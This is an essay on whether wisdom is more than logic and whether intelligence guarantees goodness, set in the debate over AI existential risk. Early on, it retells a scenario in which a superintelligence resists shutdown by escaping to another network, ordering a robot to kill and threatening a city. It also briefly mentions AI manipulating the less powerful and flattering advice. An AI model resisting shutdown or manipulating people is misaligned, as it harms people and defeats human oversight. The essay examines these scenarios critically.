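# Logic, Wisdom and Goodness in the Assessment of AI Risk

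## What logic, intelligence, wisdom and goodness mean in this debate

The debate over existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether machines that surpass people at nearly every mental task would create a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) quote his conclusion that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later argument is about that condition.

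In its everyday form the worry is that a machine which out-thinks people will rule or destroy them. Plenty of people hold something like it. According to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race, though that figure is for technology in general and not for AI by name. Three assumptions can lie behind the worry, singly or together:

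1. Wisdom is logical reasoning, so a machine that reasons better than people is wiser than people.
2. The power to destroy marks the wiser party, so a machine that could wipe people out would thereby have proved itself the wiser.
3. Intelligence either brings goodness with it or has nothing to do with goodness.

Few people would endorse any of these assumptions if they were stated outright, but they are easy to make without noticing. For example, *AI as a Pathway to Our Future* (2024), a paper on the growth of computing, places information technology on a ladder that runs from data through information and knowledge to wisdom. Read literally, the ladder implies that a machine becomes wise by processing more information. Both optimists and pessimists can hold these assumptions. People who equate wisdom with reasoning have grounds to welcome a machine that reasons better than everyone if they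 think goodness comes with reasoning, and grounds to dread it if they think reasoning is independent of goodness.

### Segerdahl's two kinds of intelligence

Pär Segerdahl (2021), who edits the Ethics Blog at Uppsala University's Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, wrote a short post about this fear. He retells the familiar story in which people try to pull out the network cable, and the superintelligence jumps to another network, orders a robot to kill them or threatens to blow up a city. He is struck by how much this machine resembles one side of human intelligence, which he calls self-assertive. It mistrusts the world, places every threat outside itself and puts its own survival first, whatever the harm to others. He thinks people who respond to the story by planning clever defences against the machine are using the same intelligence, and that the result is "an arms race in small-mindedness".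 He contrasts this with a self-examining intelligence, which looks for the causes of its failures in itself. He finds a precedent in Linnaeus, who first tried to define the human species as "Homo. Nosce te ipsum" (human being, know yourself) rather than *Homo sapiens*.

Segerdahl offers no evidence about machines, and doesn't claim to, but he usefully separates intelligence from winning. A machine that defeated every attempt to switch it off would have a great deal of self-assertive intelligence and perhaps no self-examining intelligence, and most people would hesitate to call it wise. This is a reason not to equate wisdom with reasoning power or to treat the power to destroy as a sign of wisdom. It is not a reason to dismiss the danger, since a small-minded machine can still be lethal, and a threat can be real even if people defend themselves against it in a narrow spirit. *Living with artificial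 intelligence*, a University of Cambridge article, draws a more practical lesson from the same human failings: people are far from reliably friendly to one another or to other creatures, so powerful machines will have to do a lot better than people do.

In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) proposes that designers aim for a superintelligence that is humble, cautious and "multilateral", meaning that it seeks the support of others before it acts. He illustrates how superior skill and humility can go together with a professor teaching Kant, who could out-argue any undergraduate but still allows that the undergraduate may be right on a point of interpretation. But he thinks someone would have to aim for that humility, and that there is a significant chance of extinction if people build superintelligent AI. He also suggests a Daoist version, a machine that values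 people much as a nature lover values wild animals and lets them be. Even this attractive version leaves open how the machine would treat people, since a reader, Jared Harris, objected that it might come to manipulate the less powerful invisibly, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

### Logical reasoning

Logical reasoning means drawing conclusions from premises by rules. In deductive reasoning, true premises make the conclusion certain. In *Thinking the Human(ities) in the Age of AI*, Davies gives the standard example that if all humans are mortal, then each human will die.

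In inductive reasoning the premises make the conclusion only probable. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) use the example of an intelligence test question that asks which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its fifth value is 58, so the four numbers don't rule out 58. People answer 10 because they favour the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor.

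Someone can be very good at both kinds of inference and apply that skill to questions that don't deserve it. Much of the dispute over whether wisdom is more than logic is about whether choosing the question is also a matter of logic. Davies thinks it isn't. She holds that reasoning produces knowledge, while deciding what is worth knowing takes "thinking", which she believes only a being aware of its own mortality can do. The distinction seems sound enough without the claim about mortality, which would need its own argument.

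### Instrumental and general intelligence

Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find effective means to whatever goals an agent has. An agent here is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a dog or a program. Legg and Hutter gave the best-known definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They had collected more than 70 earlier definitions, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still treats theirs as one of the main candidates.

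They also turned the sentence into a formula, which defines an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum of the total reward it can expect to collect in different environments. In each environment, the agent acts, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Simpler environments get more weight. An environment's complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the weight.

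One such environment is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. A more intelligent player also watches for biased coins and adjusts the guess. The sum depends heavily on how many environments an agent does well in. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very high reward in chess and little anywhere else, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

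No computer can calculate the sum exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. These difficulties don't affect the feature that matters most here, which is that the environment sets the goal by determining what earns reward. An agent can score equally well in an environment that rewards curing the sick and in one that rewards poisoning them, and no term in the formula measures whether the reward was worth having.

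Legg and Hutter distinguish intelligence from simply winning. They imagine a game in which a player receives a $10 note for each "yes" but, without knowing it, will be shot for saying "yes" in the thirteenth round. An intelligent player learns the pattern, says "yes" and dies, while a less intelligent player who never noticed it may say "no" and live. They remark elsewhere that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if the test were survival or number of offspring. So even on a definition that ties intelligence to success, a machine's victory over humanity would be evidence only of its intelligence, and it would take a further argument to show that the machine was wise.

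General intelligence is human-like ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, and on some accounts it includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. Suppose a lawyer works for ten years to become a partner in her firm, asks herself whether she wants to be one, and leaves to teach. Her instrumental intelligence brought her close to partnership, but Müller and Cannon would credit her general intelligence for the question she asked. They argue that even a person raised to count grains of sand for its own sake could reflect on that goal and give it up, and they see no reason why a generally superintelligent machine could not do the same. This is plausible, but whether the machine would do so, and whether its new goals would be any better, are separate questions.

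### Goals and goodness

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. If a man takes a second job to pay for a train ticket to see his daughter, seeing her is the final goal, and the job, the wages and the ticket are means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term in his orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on which final goal it could have.

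From here on, goodness means having morally adequate final goals and acting on them. Suppose two neighbours bring soup to a sick widow. One wants her to recover, and the other wants to be included in her will. They may behave the same way for months, but only the first is good in this sense. Conduct is therefore imperfect evidence of goodness, especially when the agent has something to gain by behaving well.

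The word "moral" similarly covers both competence and motivation. Moral competence is the ability to tell, predict and explain what is right or wrong, while moral motivation is caring about doing what is right. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, illustrate the difference with a dog. A person may understand that a hard kick would hurt the dog, predict that it doesn't want to be kicked, and know that most people condemn kicking dogs. That person has moral competence but may still lack the motivation to spare the dog. Myers and Everett cite research on psychopathy suggesting that some people can be highly intelligent and understand moral norms quite well while feeling little motivation to follow them. Their questionnaires measured competence by asking how far an agent knows moral norms, predicts good and bad outcomes and can justify its actions. They measured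 motivation by asking how far the agent is concerned to avoid harm, help others and be fair.

Competence plausibly grows with intelligence, since predicting that an action will hurt someone is a prediction like any other. Myers and Everett accept this. Whether motivation grows too is contested. Researchers don't always use "competence" in this sense. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as the ability to *act* in accordance with moral principles, which is closer to conduct than to knowledge.

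### Wisdom, and four positions that hold together

Wisdom is good judgement about what matters and how to live and act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) reproduces Robert Nozick's long list of what a wise person knows, including which goals matter most, which means require too much sacrifice, when a goal has been achieved well enough and which limits one has to accept. A careful reasoner could probably work out some of this. Other abilities in the entry look less like inference, such as Rosalind Hursthouse's "perceptiveness", the capacity to notice that somebody who is smiling is hurt. Aristotle's practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for and to act on it for good ends, is the classic model for the view that wisdom is more than logic.

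Some definitions put ethics into wisdom from the start. The psychologist Igor Grossmann (2024), in *Wisdom*, describes it as the judicious application of knowledge, guided by ethical principles. On a definition like that nobody can be both wise and wicked. This settles very little about machines. A machine with terrible goals would be exactly as capable as before, and people would merely have to withhold the word "wise" from it. For this reason the question whether wisdom is more than logic needs to stay separate from the question whether an intelligent agent can lack goodness. Each has two answers, and all four pairs are coherent:

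| | Intelligence and goodness cannot come apart | Intelligence and goodness can come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom is only logic | Moral truths follow by logic, and a consistent reasoner must act on them. The best reasoner is both wise and good. | Moral truths follow by logic, but a reasoner can prove them and not care. A wise machine could still do harm. |
| Wisdom is more than logic | Judging what matters also takes perception and reflection. Full general intelligence includes these, and whoever sees the good pursues it. | Judging what matters takes more than inference, and an agent can be superb at reaching its goals without that judgement or any care for others. |

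Someone could seriously hold any of the four views. Myers and Everett cite Alan Gewirth's argument that an agent contradicts itself if it doesn't respect the basic rights of other agents, which would make goodness a result of logic. They also cite Socrates, who held that virtue is knowledge and that no one knowingly does wrong. Someone who thinks such knowledge takes insight as well as inference can agree with him and still deny that wisdom is only logic. Someone who accepts that logic reveals what is right can point to the psychopathy research and add that knowing what is right doesn't motivate people unless they already care. An agent that scored high on Legg and Hutter's formula but had none of the humility Schwitzgebel wants designers to aim for would be intelligent without being wise or good.

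So even a successful argument that wisdom is more than logic doesn't settle whether intelligence can exist without goodness. For example, showing that a chess program isn't wise doesn't show whether it is safe or dangerous.

The claim that intelligence and goodness can exist separately is weaker than the claim that they are unrelated. Tall people tend to be heavier than short people, but some tall people weigh very little. Myers and Everett similarly argue that the orthogonality thesis is compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and moral alignment in practice. The third assumption therefore offers a false choice, because intelligence might make goodness more likely without guaranteeing it.

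### What each kind of evidence could show

Philosophical argument can establish which of these combinations are possible and what follows from a given definition, but not how often a possible combination occurs. History and comparisons between species bear most directly on the power to destroy. If that power shows which party is wiser, destroyers should regularly have been wiser than those they destroyed, and clear counterexamples would refute the claim.

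Studies of people can measure whether intelligence, wisdom and decent conduct tend to go together, but they cover one species and a narrow range of ability. Myers and Everett allow that human evolutionary history may have linked intelligence to morality in a way that would not carry over to machines. The existence of brilliant, wicked people refutes the claim that human-level intelligence guarantees goodness. Someone who believes that enough intelligence does guarantee goodness can still reply that these people would have been good if they were more intelligent, and no study of people can test that reply.

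Researchers can learn somewhat more from experiments on AI models than from studies of humans, because they can compare systems of very different ability. But differences in training complicate these comparisons. More capable models now tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, and Myers and Everett attribute this largely to developers' deliberate and expensive safety work rather than to intelligence itself. The most informative experiments will vary capability while holding safety training fixed, or the reverse.

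Records of AI agents' conduct show what capable systems have done when they had real tools and opportunities. One well-documented case of a capable agent doing serious harm proves that it can happen. A collection of cases can't show how often it happens, because people report incidents and seldom report uneventful days, and the agents' motives remain hard to infer. Surveys are evidence about what people believe. They can show whether people trust a machine because it seems clever, which matters a good deal if cleverness turns out to be a poor guide to goodness. They can't establish that intelligence and goodness are linked, even if most people believe they are.

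## Philosophical arguments on whether wisdom is logical reasoning

### The case for the reduction

The Stoics, a school that Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, came close to equating wisdom with correct reasoning. They believed that their ideal person, the Sage, never makes a mistake, largely because the Sage has a command of argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Stoicism, they thought that a person knows something only if no argument could make them give it up. The Sage must hold on to a claim by understanding what makes it true and why every argument against it fails, rather than out of stubbornness, and that understanding takes a mastery of formal logic.

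The Stoics took virtue to be perfected human reason, and since knowledge is the best that reason can achieve, they concluded that the virtues are forms of knowledge. Courage, for instance, is the knowledge of what to endure and what to fear. Diogenes Laertius, in his collection of philosophers' lives, *Vitae philosophorum* (translated by R. D. Hicks, 1925), reports that they defined wisdom as the knowledge of good and evil, treated vices as ignorance and regarded the wise man as the true expert in argument.

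The Stoics denied that the human mind has any irrational part. In their view, the mind itself produces anger when it assents to a thought it should have rejected, so a person who never assented wrongly would have no such passions to resist. This was their answer to the objection most people would raise, that someone can reason well and still act badly out of anger or greed.

In *Of Man*, the first part of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes made reasoning sound even more mechanical. He thought that to reason is to add and subtract, with words as well as numbers. Lawyers, in his example, add laws to facts to find out whether somebody acted rightly. A generation later, Leibniz hoped for a formal language in which two people who disagreed could calculate who was right. Hobbes was defining reason rather than wisdom, but if right and wrong can be calculated, it is natural to think of the wise person as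 the one who calculates correctly.

Wise people often seem to see what to do without reasoning, which is a difficulty for the view that wisdom is logical reasoning. The modern reply is that intuition is inference made fast by practice. The philosopher Jason Swartwood, whose view appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on current theories of wisdom, compares wisdom to expert decision-making in fields such as firefighting, which draws on intuition as well as deliberation. Suppose a fire captain orders her crew out of a house moments before the floor collapses. She can't say why she did it, but the room was too hot for such a quiet fire, and she has learned from years of fighting fires what that means. Written out, her hunch would be an ordinary inductive argument: in past cases with these signs the fire was under the floor, the signs are present now, and so the fire is probably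 under the floor. Someone who wants to reduce wisdom to logic can claim that all of a wise person's apparent insight has this structure.

The Stoics gave the most complete version of the view that wisdom is logical reasoning, but their version rests on more than logic. The Sage reasons from "cognitive impressions", which are so clear and so closely tied to the facts that they can't be false. For example, a person standing in a sunny field at noon has a cognitive impression that it is day. Sceptics such as Arcesilaus and Carneades argued that no impression is that reliable. The Stoics also based their account of the good life on physics and theology, since they thought that a perfectly rational god arranges the cosmos and that living well means living in agreement with it. Without cognitive impressions and this view of the cosmos, the Sage could still reason validly, but would have no assurance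 that the reasoning started from truths or led to anything good.

The Stoics may not have thought of the Sage mainly as a master of theory. *A good person for a crisis* (Sharpe, 2021) rejects that view and reads the Sage's wisdom as a craft of living, which consists in constantly checking one's impressions against what one already knows. On this reading, logic is one of the Sage's tools.

### Valid arguments and where their premises come from

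A valid argument, one whose conclusion follows from its premises, can still start from false premises. This matters a great deal when the premises are about what people should do. For example:

1. If an act would end all suffering, people ought to do it.
2. Painlessly killing every creature that can feel would end all suffering.
3. Therefore, people ought to painlessly kill every creature that can feel.

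When the general rule in line 1 is applied to the act in line 2, the argument has a simple form: if p then q; p; therefore q. The Stoics listed this form first among their five basic argument forms. Anyone who accepts lines 1 and 2 but not line 3 is making a logical mistake.

Nearly everyone rejects line 3. Since line 2 looks true, they conclude that line 1 is false, and this inference is as valid as the original. Logic rules out accepting the first two lines while denying the third, but it doesn't determine which of those three positions to give up. A reasoner who gave up the wrong one could commit even the worst act imaginable without making a logical error.

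The Stoics and Aristotle disagreed in this way. The Stoics held that only virtue makes a human life go better. It follows that health, wealth and freedom from pain don't, so a virtuous person is exactly as happy on the rack as before the torture began. The Stoics accepted this conclusion, whereas Aristotle had found it too absurd to take seriously. They could disagree without either making a logical error. Likewise, if Leibniz's disputants began from different premises, they would still disagree even if each calculated perfectly.

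People can give reasons for rejecting line 1, for example that a life can be worth living despite its suffering. That reason is a new premise, which somebody had to judge true. They could try to derive it from other premises, and those from others again, but the derivations have to stop somewhere.

Induction supplies many of the missing premises. Together with observation, it supports line 2 and shows that nearly everyone wants to go on living. But to conclude that people ought to let each other live, a reasoner also needs the premise that what creatures want matters, and more evidence of what they want won't establish that.

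Chiodo (2022), in *Adding wisdom to computation*, makes a related argument against relying on logic, using an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Reichenbach imagined a Hamlet who has good but indirect evidence, the word of a ghost, that his uncle murdered his father. A logician tells him that he may act on what is probable, because he will then be right in most cases. Hamlet wants to know whether he will be right in this case, and the advice leaves him without "the courage I need for my action". Chiodo thinks wisdom can help where the logician can't. In Chiodo's view, wisdom consists of practical knowledge, resilience and an awareness of limits, and a wise adviser would tell Hamlet to distrust the ghost, be patient, think about what revenge would do to real people and leave his uncle alone.

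This example doesn't show as much as Chiodo wants it to. Distrusting a ghost and thinking through the consequences are both ordinary reasoning, and a calculation could reach the same verdict. Suppose Hamlet is 80% sure that his uncle is guilty, and regards killing an innocent man as ten times as bad as letting a murderer go free. The expected badness is then 0.2 × 10 = 2 for killing his uncle and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for sparing him, so he should spare him. But if he regards killing an innocent man as only twice as bad, the expected badness of killing his uncle falls to 0.4, and he should kill him. The verdict changes when the ratio passes four. The arithmetic doesn't help him choose the ratio, which is the part of the problem that calls for good judgement.

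### Aristotle on practical wisdom and cleverness

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes several abilities that people tend to treat as one when they call someone wise. One of them, theoretical wisdom, is knowledge of the highest and most unchanging things. It includes the ability to demonstrate conclusions, but demonstrations need starting points that they can't establish, so it also includes a direct grasp of first principles, which Aristotle calls intuitive reason. Even the most logical kind of wisdom in his scheme therefore requires more than skill at deduction. He thought that Thales and Anaxagoras had theoretical wisdom, and that their knowledge was remarkable and difficult but useless, because they weren't looking for what is good for human beings.

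Practical wisdom is about things that could be otherwise and that a person can affect. Aristotle's example is the statesman Pericles, who could see what was good for himself and for people in general. Practical wisdom requires knowledge of particular cases as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meats are easy to digest, but not which meats are light, will do less for people's health than someone who knows that chicken is healthy.

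A defender of the reduction could say that the first man only lacks the premise "chicken is a light meat", and that once he has it he can reach the conclusion by logic. Aristotle agrees that deliberation has premises. He notes that either the general or the particular premise can be wrong, since a person may be mistaken that all heavy water is bad or that this water is heavy. But he thinks that people have to perceive the particular fact, in something like the way they see that the figure in front of them is a triangle. This perception comes with experience, which takes time, and that is how he explains why there are brilliant young mathematicians but no young people with practical wisdom.

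Cleverness, in contrast, is the ability to hit whatever target one has set oneself. It deserves praise if the target is a noble one, and otherwise it is "mere smartness". A bad man who is clever can deliberate correctly, in the sense that his plan gets him what he wanted, and still have got himself a great evil. Aristotle thinks practical wisdom requires cleverness but is not the same thing. His argument that it also requires goodness goes roughly as follows:

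1. Reasoning about what to do starts from a view about what is best.
2. Only a good person sees what is best, because wickedness distorts people's view of it.
3. So nobody can be practically wise without being good.

The second premise is the doubtful one. It fits an embezzler who has persuaded himself that the company owes him the money, but it doesn't obviously fit a thief who knows that stealing is wrong and steals anyway. Aristotle could answer that the thief has at most what he calls understanding, which judges what people should do, while practical wisdom also commands it. That answer is consistent, but it makes the link between wisdom and goodness depend partly on how Aristotle defines wisdom.

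Aristotle has another argument that bears more directly on logic. He says that in a craft, a person who goes wrong on purpose is better than one who can't help it, while in practical wisdom the reverse is true. A pianist who plays a wrong note as a joke is a better musician than a beginner who plays it by accident, but a man who betrays his friend deliberately is less wise than one who does so through a misunderstanding. Logical ability is like a craft in this respect, since a professor who writes a fallacious argument for an exam is no worse a logician for it. If practical wisdom were only logical skill, going wrong on purpose wouldn't make a person less wise either, but on Aristotle's view it does.

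Aristotle describes practical wisdom in two ways, and logic is not sufficient for it on either. In one passage, he writes that virtue makes people aim at the right target and practical wisdom makes them take the right means. Taken alone, this gives some support to the view that wisdom is logical reasoning, because it suggests that practical wisdom is ordinary means-end reasoning, though only in someone whose character is already good. Elsewhere, he describes practical wisdom as a true grasp of the end itself, which requires an ability to see what is worth pursuing.

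### Current theories of wisdom

Philosophers have recently tried to define precisely what makes a person wise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on wisdom covers much of this work. An earlier entry there, Sharon Ryan's *Wisdom*, examines several of the definitions, each of which faces at least one difficult case.

| Theory | The wise person ... | Awkward case |
|---|---|---|
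| Humility | believes that she isn't wise | Many people believe this about themselves and are right. |
| Humility about deep questions | doesn't think she knows the answers to philosophy's hardest questions | An honest beginner admits to knowing none of the answers. |
| Accuracy | thinks she knows something only when she does | A very cautious person knows a few trivial things and claims nothing more. |
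| Factual knowledge | knows a great deal about science, history, the arts and so on | A learned person can't cope with other people or everyday life. |
| Knowing how to live | knows how to live well | Someone has this knowledge and behaves with wild recklessness. |
| Successful living | knows how to live well and does so | A deeply depressed person gives excellent advice but has no wish to live well. |
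| Hybrid | has wide knowledge, lives well and has few unjustified beliefs | Much of what Socrates and Confucius took for knowledge has since turned out to be false. |
| Deep rationality | has justified beliefs about academic subjects and how to live, and is committed to living rationally | A good adviser in the distant past knew almost no science. |
| Skill | is skilled at living well | Someone lives superbly but can't explain to anyone else what to do. |

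Sharon Ryan's own theory, the deep rationality theory, is the modern view closest to the Stoic one. It requires a wise person to have good reasons for their beliefs but not to be right, so Socrates can again count as wise. It also includes much that people usually contrast with logic, including justified beliefs about which emotions suit which situations. A wise person believes, for example, that deep sadness suits the loss of a loved one and that rage doesn't suit spilled milk. The last difficult case for the theory comes from another philosopher, Shane Ryan, who thinks it conceivable that some people in the distant past were wise but knew little physics or chemistry.

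The theory can easily meet that objection by dropping the requirement about academic subjects. But it also requires the wise person to be committed to living rationally, and this condition matters more to whether wisdom is logic. The commitment has to be more than another justified belief, because a gambler can believe with excellent justification that he ought to go home and still place another bet. If living wisely takes this commitment as well as good beliefs, then even the most reason-centred current theory includes something besides reasoning.

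Dennis Whitcomb would disagree. The depressed adviser in the table is his example, and he says he would take the man's advice to heart, wish him a return to health and think him wise. He also contends that a deeply evil person could be wise. On his view, wisdom is knowledge, including knowledge of how to live well, and a person can have it without acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that someone who knew how to live well and refused to try would be deeply irrational, and that a deeply evil character seems incompatible with wisdom if wisdom is among the highest human virtues.

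The reply about irrationality has some force, but the one about virtue mostly restates the definition that Whitcomb rejects. People may use "wise" in two ways, for those whose advice is worth following and for those whose lives are worth imitating. Even the first use doesn't reduce wisdom to logic, because the depressed man has to know which things in life are worth having, though he lacks the desire to have them.

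Theories that treat wisdom as a skill face other difficulties. Matt Stichter, who defends such a theory, discusses the worry that people need feedback to develop a skill. An archer sees at once where the arrow landed, but someone who has talked a friend out of a marriage may never find out whether the advice was good. Cheng-hung Tsai, another defender of the skill model, concedes that people with an ordinary practical skill don't have to deliberate about its purpose. Someone can be a superb archer without ever asking whether archery is worthwhile, but a person who never asked the equivalent question about their life wouldn't seem especially wise.

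### Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist accounts

Chinese philosophers have often emphasized what wisdom does to the person who has it. Both the *Analects*, a record of Confucius's teaching, and the Daoist classic *Daodejing* connect wisdom with knowing one's own ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work arguing that, for Confucius, wise people's awareness of their limits also shapes how they take part in politics. A similar study of the *Zhuangzi*, another Daoist text, finds that humility matters there because it lets a person engage openly with the world. In both cases, humility affects how people act towards others and the things around them, as well as how accurate their beliefs are.

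Song (2021), in *Intelligence and Wisdom*, a collection of essays on AI by nine leading Chinese philosophers, finds that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism all decline to place humanity in a supreme position in the universe, and that all emphasise self-restraint, constant introspection and the pursuit of sagehood or enlightenment. This emphasis is close to the self-examining intelligence that Segerdahl contrasts with the self-assertive kind. A thinker in any of these traditions has reason to doubt that a machine becomes wise by getting better at winning arguments, because it is possible to win arguments without learning anything about oneself.

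These traditions may still be compatible with reducing wisdom to logical reasoning, however. The Stoics also demanded years of disciplined self-examination, yet they identified virtue with perfected reason. They could say that people need this discipline because vanity and fear interfere with clear thinking. Introspection may itself be reasoning about one's own motives. Self-restraint is harder to fit into the Stoic view if a person can see clearly that a desire is foolish and still have to struggle against it. The disagreement is then about whether perfect reasoning would remove the desire, as the Stoics believed, or only show that it is foolish.

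### Whether each extra ingredient is just more reasoning

So far, the things wisdom might add to logic are humility, a sense of what is relevant, perception of particular cases, a view of what matters and a commitment to act on it. Someone who thinks wisdom is just logical reasoning can reply that each of these is more reasoning, from better premises. This reply is quite convincing for some of them.

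Humility is the easiest part of wisdom to explain as reasoning. *Wise machines?* (Allen and Wallach, 2011) discusses IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that year. The show penalises wrong answers heavily, so Watson estimated how likely each of its three best answers was to be right and tried to buzz in only if the best one passed a threshold. When it tried, it was wrong 10% of the time. The 26 times it didn't try, its best guess would have been right almost 20% of the time. In a quiz, then, knowing what one doesn't know can be a matter of estimating probabilities well, and Watson, which nobody would call wise, did this better than most people.

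A quiz, though, has a fixed set of questions and known penalties. Allen and Wallach point out that a researcher with an open-ended question also has to decide when to stop looking, and that this involves value judgements about whether more effort would be worthwhile. A defender of the reduction could calculate that too, by weighing another week's work against the expected benefit of a better answer. But this leaves the same gap as Hamlet's calculation, because somebody has to say how much a better answer is worth.

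Judging which facts are relevant is harder. Allen and Wallach ask whether someone planning a trip to Mars needs to think about camels. Camels may be relevant, though they don't seem so at first, because water will be scarce on the journey and camels are very good at conserving it. Nobody has time to check everything they know for relevance to every decision. A rule for picking out the relevant facts would help, but the planner would have to know when it applies, and a second rule for that would raise the same question. At some point the planner must simply find one thing more worth thinking about than another. People seem to do this partly by feeling, and Allen and Wallach mention a brain-injured patient with few emotions who couldn't choose between two appointment dates.

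A defender of the reduction can reply that what the fire captain does is also fast inference, learned from experience. Whether that is true depends on how broadly one uses the word "inference". If it covers any process that turns information into a sensible response, then perception and the sense of relevance are both inference, but so is catching a ball, and the claim that wisdom is reasoning becomes too weak to be interesting. If it means drawing conclusions from premises by rules, as it does here, then the captain probably isn't doing it, because she has no premise about quiet fires in mind. An observer can write one down afterwards, just as a physicist can write down equations for the ball's path, but this doesn't show that she used it.

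Hobbes's word "adding" is ambiguous in the same way. A face-recognition program adds and multiplies numbers according to fixed rules. This arithmetic isn't an argument, because the numbers aren't premises about faces and the program doesn't deduce from them that the face is Anna's.

A view of what matters and a commitment to act on it are even harder to reduce to logical reasoning. Hamlet wouldn't have learned how bad it is to kill an innocent man from better premises about the world, and a better premise about gambling wouldn't have made the gambler go home. Aristotle wrote that intellect by itself "moves nothing" and that choice needs desire as well as reasoning. Someone could object that a person who fully understood the reasons to go home would go, but that is a claim about how judgement connects to motivation, and the rules of logic don't establish it.

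### Whether it follows that machines can't be wise

It is tempting to go from here to the conclusion that no machine could ever be wise:

1. Wisdom is more than logical reasoning.
2. A computer can do nothing except logical reasoning.
3. Therefore, no computer can be wise.

The argument is valid, and the previous sections support its first premise. The second premise is false if logical reasoning means drawing conclusions from premises, because the face-recognition program runs on a computer and does something else. Every computer follows rules at the level of its circuits, but neurons presumably follow the laws of physics and chemistry, and we don't conclude from this that people can't be wise.

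There might be some other reason machines can't have what wisdom adds to logic. Allen and Wallach firmly believe that no sound a priori argument, one based on reflection alone, shows either that people can build these qualities into machines or that they can't. One of their own examples has since supported their caution. They repeated Douglas Hofstadter's suggestion that Watson wouldn't have noticed anything odd about a run of clues whose answers were Sherlock Holmes's sidekick, the first head of IBM, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, and Watson itself. They took this to illustrate a central lack in computers that no one knew how to repair. Language models now recognize such patterns easily, so a machine's inability to do something today is weak evidence that no machine ever will.

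They also complain that Watson had no interest in the facts it produced, and solving the riddle doesn't answer that complaint. Similarly, they describe the computers that approve credit card payments as "ethically blind". These systems have no information about how a refusal would affect the customer, and no conception of why it might matter. Engineers could supply the information fairly easily, but it is much harder to say what would make the customer's welfare matter to the machine, or how anyone would check that it did.

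The lack of clear feedback also makes it hard to train a machine to be wise. A chess program can improve by playing millions of games because the rules determine who won, but nobody has a comparable score for whether a decision was wise. If developers train a machine on people's opinions of its advice, it may learn to give advice that people like. This practical obstacle doesn't prove that machine wisdom is impossible, and people face it too.

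Aristotle thought that what is good differs between humans and fish, and that practical wisdom differs with it. In his view, this is why people rightly call some animals practically wise when they show foresight about their own lives. If he is right, a machine might have excellent judgement about what is good for its own kind, but it wouldn't follow that it could judge what is good for people, or that it would care.

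## The argument that any level of intelligence can serve any goal

Aristotle wrote that intellect by itself moves nothing. If so, an agent could reason very well and still want something terrible. Hume gave the classic argument for this possibility in the eighteenth century, and since 2012 writers on AI have discussed a version of it called the orthogonality thesis.

### Hume and Kant on reason and the will

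In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reasoning can't make anyone act without a desire. He recognises two kinds of reasoning. One is demonstration, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up what he owes, but only because he wants to pay his debts. The other is reasoning about causes and effects, which people use to work out how to get what they want. A man who knows that a spark will set his house on fire won't try to prevent it if he doesn't care whether the house burns down.

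Hume then argues that reason can't restrain a desire either, because only an opposing impulse could do that, and on his account reason never produces one. He concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By "passions" he means all desires and emotions, even mild ones.

Hume allows that people may call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a false belief or leads them to choose means that won't work. A woman who longs for a fruit because she thinks it is delicious will stop wanting it once she learns it is sour. But in his view, a desire that involves neither mistake isn't contrary to reason, whether it is selfish or kind. Someone makes no error of reasoning by preferring the destruction of the whole world to "the scratching of my finger", or by accepting total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort.

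He also explains why people tend to think otherwise. Some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for conclusions of reason. If he is right, someone who knows a thoughtful and kind person may attribute the kindness to the thinking, and then expect a machine that thinks well to be kind too.

Hume's argument depends on his view that reason only discovers facts and relations. Kant rejected that view and tried to derive morality from reason itself, but he opens *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) by denying that talent makes anyone good. Understanding, wit and courage can all become extremely harmful if the person who has them lacks a good will. He thinks the same is true of self-control and sober reflection, which ancient philosophers had praised without reservation. A villain's "cold-bloodedness" makes him "far more dangerous",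 and also more abominable. A poisoner who stays calm, for example, can plan more patiently and is less likely to leave evidence.

So a person can accept that cleverness and goodness come apart in human beings without accepting Hume's theory of reason.

### Bostrom's thesis and the paperclip maximiser

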